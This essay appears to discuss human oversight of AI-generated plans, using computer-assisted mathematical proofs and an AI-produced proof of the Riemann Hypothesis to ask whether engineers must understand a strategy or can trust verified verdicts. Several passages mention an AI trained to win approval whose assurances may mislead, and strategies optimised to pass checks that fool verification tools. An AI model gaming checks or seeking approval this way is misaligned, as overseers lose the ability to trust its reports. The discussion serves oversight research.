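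Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a genius among Martian mathematicians. Simon proves many important results in the usual way. Later he announces results and says only that he has checked them, and the other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. If people accept the computer's result but not Simon's, it can only be because they have evidence that the computer is reliable.

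Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey a proof only to find out whether it is correct, and that an argument nobody can survey is still a proof if they have another good way to find out. Others pointed out that a long hand calculation also relies on beliefs about the physical world, such as the belief that the mathematician's attention never slipped.

Later work supports Teller on correctness. In 1997, a second team published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version in which a proof assistant checked everything, including the part that Appel and Haken had checked with their own programs. There is still an experimental element, though a smaller one, because people have to trust the checker and the machine it runs on.

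But better checks have not produced a better explanation. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians still have no conceptually elegant proof of the theorem and may never find one. A reader can follow Appel and Haken's strategy in a paragraph, but nobody can say why all the arrangements are impossible, except that a computer tried each one. A strategy for the grid could easily be like this. The engineers might understand the claim that the software has a safe response to each of 50,000 possible faults, but have no better reason to believe it than that a program checked them all.

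### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, also relied on computers. Hales reduced the problem to about 5,000 possible arrangements around a ball, then used computers to rule out the competing ones by solving around 100,000 optimisation problems. The referees could follow this strategy and were 99% certain the proof was correct, but they ran out of energy before they could certify the details.

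By Tymoczko's standard, Hales's 1998 argument was partly experimental, and the formal verification in 2014 brought it much closer to a traditional proof, although the later version was no easier for one person to survey. The preparation for the verification, much more than its result, helped people understand the proof. Hales and more than 20 collaborators had to reorganise the argument before they could write it in a formal language. They corrected errors in the original, and Hales wrote a book that set out the new version for human readers.

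This benefit came from people doing the formalising. When Claude formalised the Riemann proof, nobody first had to understand the argument well enough to write such a book. The Kepler project is therefore weak evidence that formal verification will lead people to understand a proof that an AI formalises.

### Relying on computers and experts

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person may accept a claim that she can understand and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't first have to prove that the source is reliable, just as someone working through a long proof doesn't first have to prove that her memory is. In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), he extended this argument to computers. He held that someone can know a theorem from a computer in much the way she would know it from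 her own reasoning. He therefore rejected Tymoczko's view that using the machine turns the theorem into an experimental result.

Both of Burge's conditions matter for oversight. If the engineers know that an AI was trained to win approval, they have a strong reason not to accept its assurances by default. They have less reason to doubt a proof checker, which follows a few fixed rules. Even Burge's permissive view requires that a person be able to understand what she accepts, so the engineers must understand the theorem about line loads, though they don't need to understand why it is true.

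John Hardwig reached a similar conclusion by looking at how scientists work. *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no individual does. Mathematics has the same problem on a larger scale. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* notes that no researcher can personally verify every result she needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

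This argument is convincing on whether the engineer who approves a plan can do so without understanding all of it herself, but much weaker on whether a plan can be approved when nobody understands all of it. When she relies on a metallurgist about the strength of a cable, somebody at the end of the chain has the evidence and understands it, and she can question him. Hardwig stressed in a later paper that such reliance depends on the expert's character, including his honesty and his awareness of his own limits. For the hardest parts of the Riemann proof, the chain has so far ended with proof checkers. They may deserve more confidence than most experts, but nobody can ask them what the argument depends on.

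In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she doesn't know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A simulation of a winter's weather in a million steps is an example.

Which elements matter depends on what the person checking a result wants to know. If she only wants to know whether a theorem is true, she can skip most of a 17-million-line proof, provided she knows the statement and why the checkers are reliable. Nearly all of the proof might matter if she wants to know why the theorem is true. The AI's blackout forecast is a harder case because nobody can follow the simulation, and no small program can confirm that its prediction for next winter is right.

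### What understanding adds to a verdict

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the theorem as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about its truth. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes him as saying, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding."

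Thurston had seen that publishing results without conveying understanding can drive mathematicians away from a field. Early in his career, he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians found his published proofs hard to absorb, and within a few years most of them had left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He later put much more effort into sharing his way of thinking.

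Thurston's account of what mathematics is for doesn't settle what a power company's engineers need, because the company doesn't exist to help people think more clearly. His experience with foliations is more relevant. It suggests that if the engineers receive only verdicts from a verification tool, the people who could have questioned the next strategy may lose their skills or leave.

Granville's essay on accepted proof begins with Aristotle, who held that demonstrative understanding must rest on premises that are "explanatory of the conclusion" as well as true. Alison Hills gives a more practical account in *Understanding Why* (2016). Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words and draw the conclusion from the reasons. She can also do the same in a similar case where the reasons are different. On this account, understanding is a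 set of abilities, so a colleague can't pass it on in one sentence as he could a verdict.

Some philosophers disagree and hold that understanding why something is so just means knowing the reason for it. If so, an engineer who has memorised "it works because of the reservoir" already understands the plan. But oversight requires the ability to reason from it, because a memorised reason is no use to her if she can't work out what a drought would do.

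### Views on a proof that nobody understands

The interviews in which Leonardo de Moura and Daniel Litt discussed an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took place over about 18 months, so some may date from 2025, and all came before Alpöge's announcement. Head Topics reports that Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would not count 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean as a proof for himself. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University does mathematics because he wants to understand, so he would then ask the AI how it had solved the problem. He added that people need rigorous proofs because intuition can be wrong, but that confirming an idea with a proof is different from understanding it.

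De Moura was more positive, saying that if several different checkers agreed, the proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Litt thought that a proof too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime would make him more confident of something he already believed but would hardly change his life as a mathematician.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because Ellenberg was describing what he wants for himself and de Moura was describing what the field would have gained. They could agree on every fact about such a proof and still value it differently. In June 2026, again before the announcement, Kontorovich explained the distinction in terms of journals. Editors ask whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, but Lean can check only correctness. He told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify a statement as trivial as 17 plus 18 equals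 35.

In March, Tao told Patel that a giant, messy Lean proof may not mean much to people, but that once they have it, they can take it apart. He expected some mathematicians to make a profession of removing pieces from such proofs to see which ones matter. In slides from before the announcement, de Moura also argued that people need to be able to read formal mathematics and that AI can explain it to them.

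After the announcement, Tao sounded less satisfied. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the land barren. Thurston saw something similar happen to foliations. Tao's comments are consistent with his view in March, when he was talking about what people could eventually extract from a proof. Nobody had yet had time to extract much from this one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* reports that he also noted there is at least a human author to consult.

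Others reacted similarly. James Maynard said, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He compared the proof to a volume in a library of every possible book, which Alpöge had found and taken off the shelf without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* also quotes him as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

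Mathematicians often keep working on a theorem after somebody has proved it. A guest on the radio programme Science Friday explained before the announcement that they look for another proof if the first one doesn't explain anything deep, and that they celebrate a new proof of an old theorem almost as much as a new theorem. That work has started, and on 2 December *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that draws on the shortened Lean proof and on Michael Rubinstein's guide. It doesn't derive one essential arithmetic bound, so a reader can survey the whole derivation but still has to get that bound from somewhere else.

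The grid engineers have to decide before winter, while mathematicians can wait for an explanation because nothing bad happens if a true theorem goes unexplained for ten years.

### When a reliable verdict is enough

People often rely on instruments they don't understand, and they are usually right to. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave tiny metal grids as one reason biologists may believe what they see through a microscope. Technicians draw a grid with a label in each square, shrink the drawing photographically until nobody can read it, and make a metal copy. The same labels appear under the microscope. People know what is on the grid because they made it, so a biologist can rely on this check without knowing any optics. Anyone can test a calculator the same way, with sums they can do in their head.

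The engineers can test a proof checker by giving it some proofs they know to be good and some they know to be bad. If it sorts them correctly, and separately written checkers agree with it, the engineers know why the check is reliable. This is the idea behind verifiability without transparency, the goal Zhang and colleagues set. A verdict from a checker tested this way is better evidence about line loads than an engineer's feeling that the design makes sense. Andrew Wiles had that feeling about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem he presented in 1993, which turned out to have a serious gap.

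Requiring the engineers to understand whatever they approve would also rule out the better strategies that they can check only with their tools, unless somebody could explain those strategies to them.

The comparison with instruments is weaker when developers have optimised an AI to pass a check. A microscope that shows labelled grids accurately probably shows cells accurately too, because cells don't adapt to the lens. But the AI's strategy may differ from all the test cases in the respect that matters, so a tool that was accurate on those cases may be wrong about the strategy. Using several independent checkers reduces this problem for proofs, but many fields have nothing like them. As the Hindustan Times article points out, no software can certify an unexplained answer in medicine or materials science, so doctors and engineers can't rely on a software verdict when they don't understand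 the answer.

### What someone who understands can notice

Even a perfect verdict covers only what people put in the specification. Suppose the reservoir that keeps homes warm also supplies a town with drinking water. Nobody wrote this into the specification, because nobody expected software for the grid to affect the town's water. The proof is valid and every checker accepts it, but the town runs short of water in February. An engineer who knows only that the plan passed has no reason to think about water, but one who knows that the plan works by drawing on the reservoir may well ask who else uses it.

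A better checker wouldn't catch omissions of this kind, because the theorem doesn't cover what the specification leaves out. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proved strategies have such an omission. Even a checker that never makes a mistake will accept all 20. If someone who understands each strategy notices half of the omissions, 10 get through.

Understanding also helps when conditions change. Two years after the installation, a dry autumn may leave the reservoir half full. In principle, the proof's list of assumptions covers this, and a monitoring program could raise an alarm if one fails, but a list of 3,000 assumptions doesn't show which ones the plan depends on most or what to do when one fails. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, make a similar point about information theory, the mathematics behind data compression and communication. To adapt a new result to practical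 constraints, engineers need the ideas behind the construction as well as the theorem. The paper therefore rates a result's explanation on a separate scale from its verification, since even a polished explanation doesn't make a result correct.

The argument from responsibility is less clear. After a blackout, the public will want to know why the engineers approved the plan, and "the checker accepted it" sounds like an excuse. Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without understanding as meaningless. That seems too strong. A pilot who lands in fog on her instruments is responsible for the landing, although she may not know how the radio receiver works. She must know when to trust the instruments and when to stop. By the same standard, an engineer can take responsibility for approving the line-load theorem if she knows why the check is reliable and exactly what it covers. She can't take responsibility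 for the town's water in this way, because the check didn't cover it.

How much the person checking needs to understand depends on how much the specification leaves out. For a narrow rule that people have used for years, a reliable verdict may be enough. For a plan that affects a whole region, she needs to know at least what it relies on and what it gives up. She can learn this without reading the code, just as a reader can learn the strategy of Appel and Haken's four-color proof without going through each case.

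### Whether a group can understand

Perhaps nobody in the control room can understand the whole plan. Kevin Buzzard, whose questions guided the checks of the Riemann proof, told Live Science that mathematics already has papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole. "And that's fine," he said. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how proof checkers extend this way of working by letting people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct.

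Hardwig suggested that a group might know what none of its members knows. This idea can be extended to understanding, provided the group can answer questions that no member could answer alone. Suppose a software engineer knows that a plan draws on a reservoir, and a water engineer knows that the town drinks from it. Between them they have everything they need to see the problem, but if they never talk, nobody will see it, and it would be odd to say that the group understands the plan. For the group to answer questions that depend on both engineers' knowledge, somebody has to know enough about each part of the plan to bring the right people together.

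Buzzard's example is less demanding because coauthors mainly have to agree on what each part of their paper proves, and Lean can enforce that agreement exactly. No program does the same for a software engineer and a water engineer, who may not know that their parts are connected.

Adding an AI to the group makes this harder to judge. According to Head Topics, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes that AI will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. If the AI explains the reservoir to the two engineers and they can then reason about it themselves, the group has gained some understanding. If they only ask the AI each time whether there is a problem, they are relying on another verdict.

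### Tests of understanding

A person's own feeling that she understands is a poor guide. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People then wrote out step by step how the devices work, and afterwards rated their own understanding lower. The engineers therefore need to test what people can do. Hills's abilities suggest four tests:

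- **Predicting a new case.** As in the final test for oversight assistants, the engineer predicts what the software will do in an emergency that the explanation doesn't mention.
- **Finding a planted error.** A colleague changes one step so that the plan no longer works, and she has to find the change.
- **Saying what would make the plan fail.** She lists the conditions that would defeat it, such as a half-empty reservoir. Simulations show whether they would, and a search for other failures shows what she left out.
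- **Explaining it to someone else.** She explains the plan to a colleague who hasn't seen it, and the colleague takes the prediction test. This gives no credit for an explanation that only sounds good.

She should take the tests without the AI. Otherwise a good score may show only that the AI is good at answering questions. Colleagues who have seen only the verdict should take them too, for comparison.

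*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, tested how well people could predict what small AI classifiers would do, before and after seeing automatically generated explanations. Across five kinds of explanation and more than 2,000 responses, predictions clearly improved in only a few cases. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped. The models and explanations are old, but the finding about ratings is a good reason to test people's understanding instead of asking them whether an explanation helped. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did better on new puzzles afterwards, which is more encouraging, but that study had no control group.

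Saunders and colleagues found that people caught more hidden flaws in summaries when they could see a model's criticisms. This measured how well a person and a tool work together. The researchers did not then remove the criticisms to see what people had learned.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested people without the tool in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the rest. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. Participants who had asked the assistant to explain things, instead of just having it write the code, tended to score better, but they chose to work that way and may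 have been keener to learn from the start. The programmers were also writing code, and people checking a finished strategy might learn more or less than they did.

Researchers seem to have studied the other two tests less in AI-assisted checking. Asking what would make a plan fail may be the most useful of the four for the grid, because it is the most likely to bring up the reservoir. It also takes little effort. The engineers should write their own lists before they see the AI's, as they should when they split a plan into questions. Control room staff could take the test as a group, with no more time than they would have to respond to a real fault, to find out whether the water engineer's knowledge reaches the operators.
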